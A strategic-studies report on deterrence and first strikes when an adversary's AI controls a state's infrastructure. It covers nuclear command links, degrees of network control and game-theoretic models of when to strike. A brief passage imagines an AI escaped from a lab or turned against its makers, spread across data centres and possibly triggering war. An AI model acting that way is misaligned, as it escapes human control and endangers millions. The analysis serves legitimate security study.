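# Deterrence and first strikes when an adversary's AI controls a state's critical infrastructure

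## How retaliation deters attack, and what it means to control a rival's infrastructure

Deterrence means preventing an act by making whoever is considering it expect to fail or be punished. Between nuclear-armed states it works mostly through punishment. A government holds back from destroying its rival because it expects to lose its own cities in return. For a state to retaliate, sensors must detect the attack, a leader must decide to respond, the order must reach the forces, and a crew must carry it out. Computers are now involved in nearly every step. An adversary whose artificial intelligence could switch off those computers, or the power and telephone networks around them, might leave a state unable to use its warheads even if all of them were intact.

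How should a state reason when an adversary's AI controls its critical infrastructure, and how would it probably reason in practice? In this report, the "threatened state" is the one whose systems may be switched off, and the "controlling side" is the state or AI able to switch them off.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that even a state far ahead in AI cannot fully impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival as long as nuclear deterrence holds. If AI undermines deterrence, that state could do so. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

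### Why survival counts for more than size

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable the other side's forces before they can be used. Second-strike capability is the ability to hit back with unacceptable force after absorbing such an attack. If both sides have it, striking first is suicidal. Second-strike capability also limits how far a rival can coerce a state short of war. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's. The United States still cannot push Russia very far on matters Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

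Albert Wohlstetter (1958) gave the classic warning against taking this ability for granted in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (printed in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959), the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. He attacked the prevailing belief that two sides with hydrogen bombs had automatically reached a stalemate. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, and a missile for each, would still be mad to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets, but Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were spread over ten sites, each in a shelter that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, a given bomber would have around a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

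So counting weapons, or matching the enemy's, misses the point. An Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on the essay put the test as "what we would have left". Wohlstetter broke that test into six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force must clear:

1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
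4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. get past fighters and missile defences;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Extra weapons help with most of the wartime hurdles, because the losses there fall weapon by weapon. They help much less with deciding and communicating, which a whole force may share. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has *n* weapons, that each has an independent chance *q* of surviving and getting through, and that the order to fire gets out with probability *c*. The chance that at least one weapon lands is then

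*c* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

With a hundred weapons and *q* at only 5 per cent, the part in brackets already exceeds 99 per cent, so the chance of retaliation is almost equal to *c*. Doubling the arsenal adds almost nothing, but cutting *c* from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the chance of retaliation from about 89 per cent to about 10. Real forces are more complicated, because silos, bombers and submarines receive orders by different routes, and some crews, including those on British submarines, hold instructions for the case of lost contact. Still, the arithmetic shows why an attacker might prefer to target the communication links rather than the weapons.

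Wohlstetter had noticed that hiding a weapon from the enemy also makes it harder for its owner to communicate with it. Submarines were good at surviving, but they and every other mobile platform had "severe problems" in receiving orders, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.

Two further points in the essay apply to AI. First, the attacker can study how the defender performs at each hurdle and choose when to strike, so a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can do shouldn't be reassured by that ignorance. Second, secret inventions happen. Wohlstetter's cautionary example was the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who in 1956 thought it fairly safe to disregard the possibility of a secret device that would transform the military situation, and a few pages later wrongly doubted that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental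 missile.

Wohlstetter's framework has held up better than his forecasts. He feared that the United States might lack the power to deter an attack at critical junctures in the 1960s, but no attack came. In *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2003) counts the Cold War as evidence that the threat of retaliation was enough. But the United States moved missiles into hardened silos and submarines during the 1960s, so the absence of an attack does not show whether a more exposed force would have deterred one as well.

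### Three ways to take retaliation away

Lalwani and Winter-Levy list three ways a state could remove a rival's second strike. It could destroy the weapons, which means finding every submarine and mobile launcher and hitting them all at nearly the same moment. It could cut the command links, so that surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it could build missile defences good enough to intercept whatever the rival launches. Strategists use the term "splendid first strike" for one that leaves the victim unable to retaliate, and they have usually pictured it as the physical destruction of the whole arsenal.

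An adversary's AI threatens a state's ability to retaliate mainly through the command links, because control over networks gives access to them. It could use a disabling attack, which stops weapons or infrastructure from working without destroying them, usually through computer networks. It could also target the software in the weapons themselves, with much the same result. The attacker does not need to find any submarines, but they remain armed and crewed, so the attacker is safe only while the disruption lasts. If it wears off after a day, the attack has only postponed retaliation, unless the attacker has used that day to destroy the weapons.

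### From warning sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors and communications links through which a state decides on and orders a launch. The American system is a useful model because so much about it is public. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork of more than 250 components that grew over decades. This section treats it as a chain with four parts.

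The first step in retaliation is detecting the attack. Infrared satellites pick up a missile's heat within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the United States assesses an attack using two sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. An intruder trying to fake or hide an attack would therefore have to corrupt both sources consistently.

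In the United States, the president alone then decides whether to retaliate. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon supports the president and senior officials, and the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can take over if the command centres on the ground are destroyed. The president has little time to decide, because an intercontinental missile travels between Russia and the United States in under half an hour.

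The order then goes out as an Emergency Action Message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. It can travel by landline, undersea cable, radio or hardened satellite, and another aircraft, the E-6B, relays messages to the submarines. The launch crews who receive the order act only if they can recognise it as valid.

Nuclear command and control has to satisfy what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, restate this as a computer security policy under which authorised people can always detect a threat and launch a response, and unauthorised people can never launch. An attacker can target the first requirement by disabling the system, or the second by forging orders. The two requirements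 are in tension, which a saboteur can exploit. The more strictly a crew refuses to fire without a valid order, the more an enemy gains by blocking the order.

Avin and Amadae also concede that it is hard to trace a convincing path from a break-in at a peripheral system to an unauthorised launch, and about as hard to describe how an outsider would stop an authorised one.

### Degrees of control

An AI's "control" of a country's infrastructure can mean quite different powers. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of the techniques that intruders use. MITRE (2020) extended it to industrial control systems, the computers that run power transmission, refineries, wastewater plants and transport. The catalogue's terms help distinguish four degrees of control.

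The lowest degree of control over a rival's infrastructure is hidden access, where the intruder is inside the network but has changed nothing. The second is the power to disrupt a system once. This is close to what MITRE calls "denial of control", where operators temporarily cannot adjust a process, though it may keep running. The third is the power to keep systems down. MITRE's "loss of control" is a sustained condition in which operators cannot issue commands even after the interference has stopped. The highest degree is the power to operate the system, or "manipulation of control", where the intruder changes settings and sends its own commands. The intruder may also feed operators false readings so that the plant appears normal when it is not.

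Hypothetical cases show how the same degrees apply to civilian and military systems:

| Degree of control | Power and water | Telecoms and transport | Military networks and NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access | An intruder sits in a utility's control network and touches nothing | An intruder copies call records and freight schedules | An intruder reads readiness reports and maps relay stations |
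| Power to disrupt once | A city loses electricity or pumped water until crews switch to manual operation | Phones or rail signals fail for some hours | A command post loses contact in the middle of a crisis |
| Power to keep systems down | Repairs fail because the intruder returns or has ruined the controllers | A port or a mobile network stays shut for weeks | Orders cannot reach the forces during an attack or its aftermath |
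| Power to operate | The controlling side picks which districts have light and sets the chemical dosing of drinking water | It reroutes trains and forges messages | It shows false missile tracks to warning centres or, at the extreme, sends orders that crews accept |

How much a given degree of control matters depends on how quickly an outage in that system does serious harm. A city can put up with a few hours without power, so a blackout becomes a mortal threat only if the controlling side can sustain it. In nuclear command, a half-hour outage means little on an ordinary day, but one timed to the flight of incoming missiles could prevent a state from launching its silo-based missiles before they are hit. For those missiles, the power to disrupt command once may do as much harm as permanent control of the network. Submarines can wait for contact to return, so cutting them off would help an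 attacker only if it could keep control.

The degrees of control also differ in how much they depend on secrecy. Hidden access is useful only until the victim finds it, and using it even once shows the victim where to look. A side that can only disrupt systems may therefore be able to do so only once. A side that can keep them down has less reason to fear discovery, because the victim may be unable to restore them even after learning exactly what happened.

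### Where the armed forces lean on civilian systems

The columns of the table are not independent, because most troops and equipment in a rapid American mobilisation would travel by civilian railway, commercial port and civilian airport, according to The Cipher Brief's *By Land, Sea and Air, U.S. Military Faces Cyber Threats to Mobility*. US Transportation Command moves American forces around the world. In written testimony to the Senate on its behalf, General Reed called commercial partners the command's "Fourth Component" and said they supply petroleum infrastructure and global networks, among other things, in wartime. Protection has not kept up with this dependence. The Pentagon has publicly identified the strategic ports, rail corridors and airports, but The Cipher Brief (2026) complained in July that many of the public and private bodies responsible for them would meet for the first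 time during a national emergency.

Nuclear command is better insulated, but not completely, because it has its own hardened satellites and airborne command posts. Cortino and Murphy note that it uses both commercial and government infrastructure, and that some of its links are simple phone lines. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Pentagon has looked to commercial systems for future improvements.

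An AI spreading through civilian networks might therefore cripple a state's ability to move an army well before it affected the state's ability to launch a missile. That would be dangerous, because the state would have lost much of its conventional response while its nuclear weapons still worked.

Avin and Amadae call systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces "entangled", and give satellites, intelligence gathering and logistics as examples. An attacker may disable an entangled satellite to hamper a conventional campaign, perhaps without knowing that it also has a nuclear role, and the victim may mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that American defence officials have said an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) assets during a conflict would be highly escalatory. An AI could therefore gain military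 leverage from entangled systems and accidentally start a nuclear crisis in doing so.

### Whose AI it is

The discussion so far has treated the controlling side as a rival government with a powerful tool. In Avin and Amadae's scenario, for example, country A uses machine learning to find weaknesses in country B's nuclear computer systems, then works through hijacked machines in third countries to hide its role. Deterrence can still work here. Country A has cities, armed forces and leaders who want to stay alive, so country B can threaten it or bargain with it. Country B's difficulty is in showing who was responsible and in keeping the means to retaliate.

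An AI that acts for no state, such as one that has escaped from a laboratory or turned against the government that built it, has no capital city that a state could threaten to destroy. It may run on data centres in several countries, including the threatened state, and a missile strike on the country where it originated would kill people who may themselves have lost control of it. Whether threats could deter such an AI depends on its goals and on what it needs to keep running.

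A state that finds a capable AI in its power grid may not know whether a rival ordered the intrusion, failed to prevent it, or has been infiltrated too. Retaliating against the rival makes sense only if it ordered the intrusion, or perhaps if it failed to prevent it and the threat of retaliation might push it to shut the AI down.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A state that expects to lose its second-strike capability may consider using its forces while it still has them. Strategists distinguish pre-emptive attacks, launched because the attacker believes the other side is about to strike, from preventive attacks, launched because it believes the other side will become too strong later. The RAND study *Striking First* (2006) describes the preventive attacker as wanting "to fight sooner rather than later".

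RAND treats Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 as the archetype of pre-emption. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, Arab leaders were talking of war, and Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long without wrecking its economy. Betts is sceptical of first strikes in general but thinks this one was clearly right. He also cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century.

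The standard example of a preventive strike is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Israel feared what Iraq might later build, although no Iraqi attack was imminent. Betts doubts that the raid achieved much. In 1981 Iraq does not appear to have been close to having the reprocessing or enrichment plants that a weapons programme needs, and it had an enrichment capability within a decade. The bombing may have spurred the programme as easily as slowed it.

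International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones, so governments have a strong reason to call their attacks pre-emptive. After the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the action pre-emptive, arguing that Israel was about to attack and Iran would then hit American forces. The Arms Control Association points out that an American official had made clear the same day that there was no imminent nuclear threat.

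A state facing an AI in its command networks fits neither case well. It may see no missiles being readied and no date for an attack, which makes a strike look preventive. But it may also be days from losing its power to respond, and that urgency is typical of pre-emption. *Striking First* records a proposal by some legal scholars, who had Osirak in mind, that a state should be allowed to act if it is about to lose the ability to forestall a threat, even though the enemy's attack is not imminent. This comes close to the AI case, but as of 2006 the proposal had not won wide acceptance, and it leaves open how sure a state must be that it is about to lose that ability.

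## The choice between striking, waiting and conceding

A threatened state can strike while its forces still work, wait to learn more about the danger, or concede what the controlling side demands. The controlling side can use its control or hold back. A small model helps show which beliefs would push either side to attack. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. Only their relative sizes affect the results.

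### When a disabling attack pays

Suppose the controlling side is considering a disabling attack on its rival's nuclear command. It gains *G* if the attack succeeds, loses *L* if retaliation gets through, and puts the chance of retaliation at *r*. If holding back costs it nothing, the attack pays on average when (1 − *r*)*G* is greater than *rL*, which is the same as

*r* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, losing its own cities would be a hundred times as bad for the controlling side as disarming its rival would be good. The threshold is then 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. A government that was 98 per cent sure of success should still hold back, because its 2 per cent chance of failure is above the threshold.

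Suppose the order to retaliate can travel by any of four independent channels, and the weapons themselves are safe. An attacker that can close each channel with 99 per cent reliability closes all four with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. That leaves *r* at about 4 per cent, so deterrence holds. At 99.9 per cent per channel, *r* falls to about 0.4 per cent and deterrence fails. The break-even point is about 99.75 per cent per channel.

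These results depend heavily on the channels being independent. If all four run the same faulty software, an attacker who can exploit the fault only has to succeed once.

| What the attacker can do | Chance of retaliation (*r*) | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Close each of four independent channels with 99% reliability | 3.9% | No |
| Close each of four independent channels with 99.5% reliability | 2.0% | No |
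| Close each of four independent channels with 99.9% reliability | 0.4% | Yes |
| Close all four through one shared flaw, with 99% reliability | 1.0% | Almost exactly break-even |
| Close all four through one shared flaw, with 99.5% reliability | 0.5% | Yes |

Relying on a shared flaw is also risky for the attacker, because the whole attack depends on the flaw still being there. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the defender has secretly repaired it, *r* is at least 2 per cent, which is enough to restore deterrence. Real attackers could seldom estimate *r* this precisely, since nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's live command system.

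The value of victory matters as much as the reliability of the attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) solves essentially the same condition for the value of victory above which a first strike is worthwhile. With *r* at 3.9 per cent and *L* at 1,000, that threshold is about 41. Four independent channels, each with a 1 per cent chance of surviving, would therefore deter a government that valued victory at 10 but not one that valued it at 50. A government that expected superintelligence to make its dominance permanent might well use the higher figure.

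### The fear of being struck first

So far, holding back has cost the controlling side nothing. That is a poor assumption if the threatened state might strike first. Let *q* now stand for the chance that it will, and *H* for the harm that its strike would do. Holding back then has an expected cost of *qH*. If a successful disabling attack would also prevent the strike, the threshold becomes

*r* < (*G* + *qH*) / (*G* + *L*)

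With *q* at 0.1 and *H* at 1,000, the threshold rises from about 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. The four independent channels with *r* at 4 per cent were enough to deter a government that felt safe, but they stop being enough once *q* reaches just 3 per cent. Fear can therefore undo deterrence even if neither side has built a new weapon or found a new flaw.

This model derives from one by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation. His paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) used "critical risk" to mean the probability of being attacked at which a government is indifferent between striking and waiting. In the example above, the critical risk is 3 per cent. Ellsberg wanted American planners to keep the Soviet Union's critical risk high, so that an ambiguous warning would not prompt a Soviet strike.

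Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put slow, unprotected missiles in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, because a surprise attack could destroy them, but they would do a lot of damage if America fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore have more to fear from waiting and hardly more to fear from striking. Submarines had the opposite effect. By the same reasoning, a state that finds an intruder in its command network increases the danger if it makes vulnerable missiles ready to launch faster, because this raises *q* and barely changes *r*. Adding an independent communications channel raises *r* without making a first strike any more attractive.

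Each side's fear of being attacked may increase the other's. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this idea in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980 edition). In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects this, and so on.

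Schelling found that calculating players do not spiral in this way. In his game, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking without good reason. If that chance is 20 per cent for both, waiting is still better than attacking (0.64 against 0.4), and both sides can see this. As long as the chance stays below 50 per cent for both, thinking about each other's fears adds nothing to the danger. Once it passes 50 per cent for either side, both attack at once. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions under which a crisis stays completely stable even though striking first has advantages.

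The spiral does appear when people act out of nervousness or depend on warning systems that make mistakes. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber or dismiss a real bomber as a bird, and with given equipment, reducing one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will launch on less evidence, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. Its rival then has reason to require less evidence too. Schelling showed that both can end up worse off than if they had agreed to be less alert.

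An AI inside a warning network would probably make this worse, because operators who know that their screens may show false data cannot fully trust an alarm or the absence of one. Schelling suggested that a rich state might want to pay for improvements to its rival's alert system. A controlling side that did not want to attack would have a similar reason to help the threatened state secure its sensors.

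A state might attack because it wrongly believes that its rival is about to gain the means to disarm it. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do.

### When the threatened state should strike

Whether the controlling side has good reason to fear a first strike depends on what the threatened state would choose. Suppose the threatened state would lose 600 by striking now, including its losses in the war that follows, and 800 by conceding. The state believes with probability *p* that the adversary is hostile, meaning the adversary will use its control to extract the concession. If the adversary is not hostile, the state loses nothing by waiting.

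Suppose too that waiting for one period reveals whether the adversary is hostile, but that with probability *d* the option to strike has gone by then. A state that waits and finds itself facing a hostile adversary will strike if it still can, at a cost of 600, and otherwise concede at a cost of 800. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

*p* × [(1 − *d*) × 600 + *d* × 800] = *p*(600 + 200*d*)

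Striking now costs 600 whatever the adversary intended. Conceding now costs 800, which is never better than waiting.

| Chance that the adversary is hostile (*p*) | Cost of waiting if the option to strike is sure to go (*d* = 1) | Striking now is better if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 240 | Never |
| 0.75 | 600 | Never |
| 0.8 | 640 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 720 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 760 | 0.16 |

At *p* = 0.3 the state should wait even if it is certain to lose its ability to strike. In the model, being about to lose that ability is never enough to justify a strike, though some legal scholars propose that a state should be free to attack when it is about to lose the power to forestall a threat. The state must also be more than 75 per cent sure that the adversary is hostile, because the loss from striking is 75 per cent of the loss from conceding.

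At *p* = 0.9 the decision depends on *d*, and the break-even point is a one-in-three chance that the state loses its forces before it learns the truth. Anything that keeps the forces working for longer or reveals the adversary's intentions earlier favours waiting, because it makes the state more likely to get clear evidence before it loses the option to strike.

The case for striking also assumes that the strike works. Suppose that one time in four it leaves the adversary's control intact, so the state fights a war and then has to concede anyway. The expected cost of striking rises to 600 + 0.25 × 800, or 800, and striking is no better than waiting, however strong the state's suspicion. A strike would therefore have to succeed more than three times in four, which is a demanding standard for an attack on software that may have copies in several countries.

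The argument for a first strike depends on conceding being worse than war. If a strike again always works but the loss from conceding is 200, a state that waits and discovers that its adversary is hostile will concede, whether or not it could still strike. It loses at most 200 by waiting and 600 by striking, so striking is never the best choice at any value of *p* or *d*.

A controlling side that understood this could influence *q*. It is in most danger of a first strike when it looks hostile, is nearing full control and seems likely to demand a lot. It can reduce the danger by demanding less or by staying out of the systems on which retaliation depends.

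### Loss of options

A state has lost its options, or is in "checkmate", when every other move is worse than accepting its adversary's terms. With conceding set at 800, the state in the model reaches this position if the adversary turns out to be hostile and the state can no longer strike. While the state can still strike, the adversary cannot extract more than 600 from it, because the state would fight rather than give up more, but that limit disappears once the option to strike is gone.

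Whether a state is in checkmate depends on what the adversary demands. If the adversary wants something worth only 200, conceding is the best move even for a state whose missiles all work. So anyone who claims that AI could put a state in checkmate should specify the demand. The list of moves should also include refusing the demand and living through the attack. If the resulting blackout would mean a loss of 500 and the demand is worth 800, refusing is grim but better than conceding. The simple model leaves out this option by assuming that refusing is worse than conceding.

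The chess image fits in one way, since a player can lose with most of the pieces still on the board and without the king being taken. Similarly, a state could lose its freedom of action while its submarines were still at sea and without the adversary switching anything off.

The comparison to checkmate is misleading in other ways. Chess players can see the whole board and know when a position is lost, but a state might wrongly believe that it still has a working deterrent, or that it has lost one. Unlike a checkmated player, a government can always act, though some of its options may be disastrous. Checkmate also ends the game, whereas a state that gives way today may later repair its networks and find allies. A nuclear war might have no winner, because it could leave both sides far worse off than a settlement would.

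### Why states fight when both could do better

The controlling side chooses its demands. Why wouldn't it ask for something that the threatened state would rather give up than fight over?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examined why rational states go to war when both would do better by settling. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. Because fighting destroys value, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they failed to reach such a settlement. Fearon finds two convincing explanations.

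Private information is one obstacle to a settlement. Each government knows things about its forces and its resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not change their minds just by announcing that its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. An adversary with secret access to a state's power grid has the same difficulty, because proving its access may help the victim remove it.

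The other explanation is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage later. In Fearon's account, this problem drives preventive war. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it doesn't expect the rival ever to attack.

An example shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 each year, and both value the whole future stream at 10. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today and no chance next year. Fighting now is worth 7 to it, minus the damage it would suffer in the war. Keeping the peace is worth at most 1, because its rival can offer it everything this year but will be free to take everything from next year on. The declining state therefore does better by fighting if the damage would be less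 than 6. The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed that threshold if a border province were at stake, but the comparison would be closer if the stake were the state's independence.

Fearon's main example is Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. Russia was growing stronger and could not credibly promise to leave the Balkans alone once it could press harder there. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

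First-strike advantages create a commitment problem. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. If attacking first improves a state's chance of winning enough, no peaceful division of the stakes can hold, because at least one side would always gain by attacking. If the states are risk-neutral, this happens when the gap between a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if it is attacked first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stakes.

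A disabling attack would affect both sides of that comparison, widening the gap and lowering the attacker's costs by suppressing retaliation. Even so, Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. In July 1914 European leaders overestimated the value of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. More plausibly, such advantages leave less room for agreement when something else has already gone wrong.

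Fearon considered a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided, but found it less persuasive because states can usually add side payments or link issues. Powell (2006) later argued that war over indivisible stakes is also a commitment problem.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. It puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 per cent. That figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but the argument that follows does not depend on the exact number. A country with such an advantage could break any treaty it had signed, and no coalition could punish it. Its rivals might gladly accept a share of the wealth from superintelligence if they could trust the offer. Because they can't, they may consider attacking while the outcome is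 still open. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project for this kind of reason.

In the model, the commitment problem can turn a loss of 200 into a loss of 800. The controlling side may ask for something modest and mean it, but the threatened state has to consider what that side will ask for next year. To make a modest demand believable, the controlling side may have to give up some of its power. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers once did something similar by allowing each other compensating territorial gains. Proving that every copy of an intrusion tool has been deleted is much harder than proving that a province has been handed over, because the handover can be done in public.

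### What the model leaves out

Ellsberg wrote that a framework of this sort is "in no sense a machine for providing answers". Its results depend on which losses the modeller includes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China to AGI as a game in which both countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring more growth. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the contest less stable, but including dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intended, could create conditions for cooperation.

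One large omission is misperception. The model treats *p*, *q*, *d* and *r* as sensible estimates, but leaders may cling to bad ones. A rational government should take an opponent's refusal to back down as evidence that the opponent is militarily stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way during a crisis. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) goes further than the model and assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. That assumption is especially doubtful when intrusions are secret.

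The model also treats each state as one person. Fearon points out that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A president who expected to lose office after conceding might act as though it meant a loss of 800 when the country would lose 200, which is enough to change the best choice from waiting to striking.

Third parties can also affect the choice. Schelling cites work by Arthur Lee Burns on "catalytic war", in which an outsider provokes two suspicious states into fighting by staging an attack that either might have carried out. An AI that acts for no state could start such a war, on purpose or by accident. Allies could make war less likely by lending a threatened state communications links or by making a concession less damaging.

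The figure of 600 includes only the losses of the state that strikes, not the deaths on the other side, where most of the people killed would have had no say over the AI. If the threatened state counted those deaths and the total passed 800, no values of *p* and *d* would make a first strike the best choice. Many people would reject the calculation altogether because they believe a government must not kill millions of people to prevent something its adversary might never do.

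## The case that retaliation would survive

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will let one nuclear power disarm another. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article reprinted as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), and discussed it weapon by weapon in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They expect AI to be powerful, but doubt that an attacker could get enough things right at once when the defender can often spoil the plan cheaply.

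The attacker has to be nearly perfect because a few surviving weapons can do so much damage. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker that destroys everything else and misses one boat could still lose most of its large cities. In the earlier example, a disabling attack was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below about 1 per cent. To meet that threshold against ten submarines, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of sinking each one, assuming the chances are independent. If it also had to destroy a hundred mobile launchers, it would need a chance of about 99.99 per cent against every target.

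Those figures may overstate the difficulty. One breakthrough in tracking could expose a whole fleet, and the attacker can stop a given weapon in more than one way.

Some strategists also deny that the attacker needs a perfect strike. In the long-running dispute Winter-Levy describes, most academics think that losing as many cities as even a tenth of a large arsenal could destroy would make victory meaningless, while supporters of "damage limitation" see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation. In the model, cutting the expected loss from 1,000 to 100 raises the threshold from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so a government that thinks this way would accept much worse odds.

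### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An AI might detect them better by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellite images of faint wakes and underwater drone patrols, and finding patterns that no human analyst would notice.

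Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimated how large a search for American submarines would have to be. They considered a hypothetical quantum sensor that could detect a submarine's magnetic field from 5 kilometres away, compared with a few hundred metres for conventional instruments. Each sensor would cover about 79 square kilometres, but American submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean. Watching that whole area continuously would take nearly four million sensors. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 drones constantly in the air, comparable to the number of airliners in flight at any moment, or 100,000 under water, comparable to the number of ships at sea. Better software could make each sensor more effective, but somebody would still have to build and deploy the fleet, and the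 rival would probably notice.

Most recent specialist work also suggests that missile submarines will remain hard to find. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offered a real improvement, though an incremental one. Winter-Levy cites Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, for the view that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, were much less confident, and warned that submarines may be unable to evade new detection methods.

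The case is strongest for the United States, whose submarines sail straight into open ocean. Soviet submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the US Navy tracked them fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never well enough for a disarming first strike. Fetter and Sankaran think magnetic sensors might detect submarines at a choke point such as the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan. Russia and China can reduce this danger by keeping their submarines in defended waters near home. Britain has no nuclear forces except its missile submarines and may have only one on patrol, so an attacker might need to find just one boat.

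### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide under nets and bridges or in tunnels and move in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. Winter-Levy concedes that finding them is the sort of problem AI is good at. The United States probably collects more imagery than its analysts can read, and Beijing parades its launchers in public, so there are plenty of pictures to train an AI on. In most published models, the attacker then uses nuclear warheads to bombard the area where the launcher might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

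Thomas MacDonald, whose work Lalwani draws on, simulated tracking the launchers with radar satellites in *Hide and Seek* (2021). He found that it would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the defender could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. The argument probably depends more on the countermeasures than on the cost, because launch prices have fallen. Fetter and Sankaran report that putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy.

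Many of these countermeasures need little technology. A state can put nets over roads, build decoys, jam radar or make its trucks faster. In open country, a truck that moves twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large by the time a warhead arrives. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even an attacker that knows exactly where a launcher is must send the location to its forces and get a weapon there before the launcher moves.

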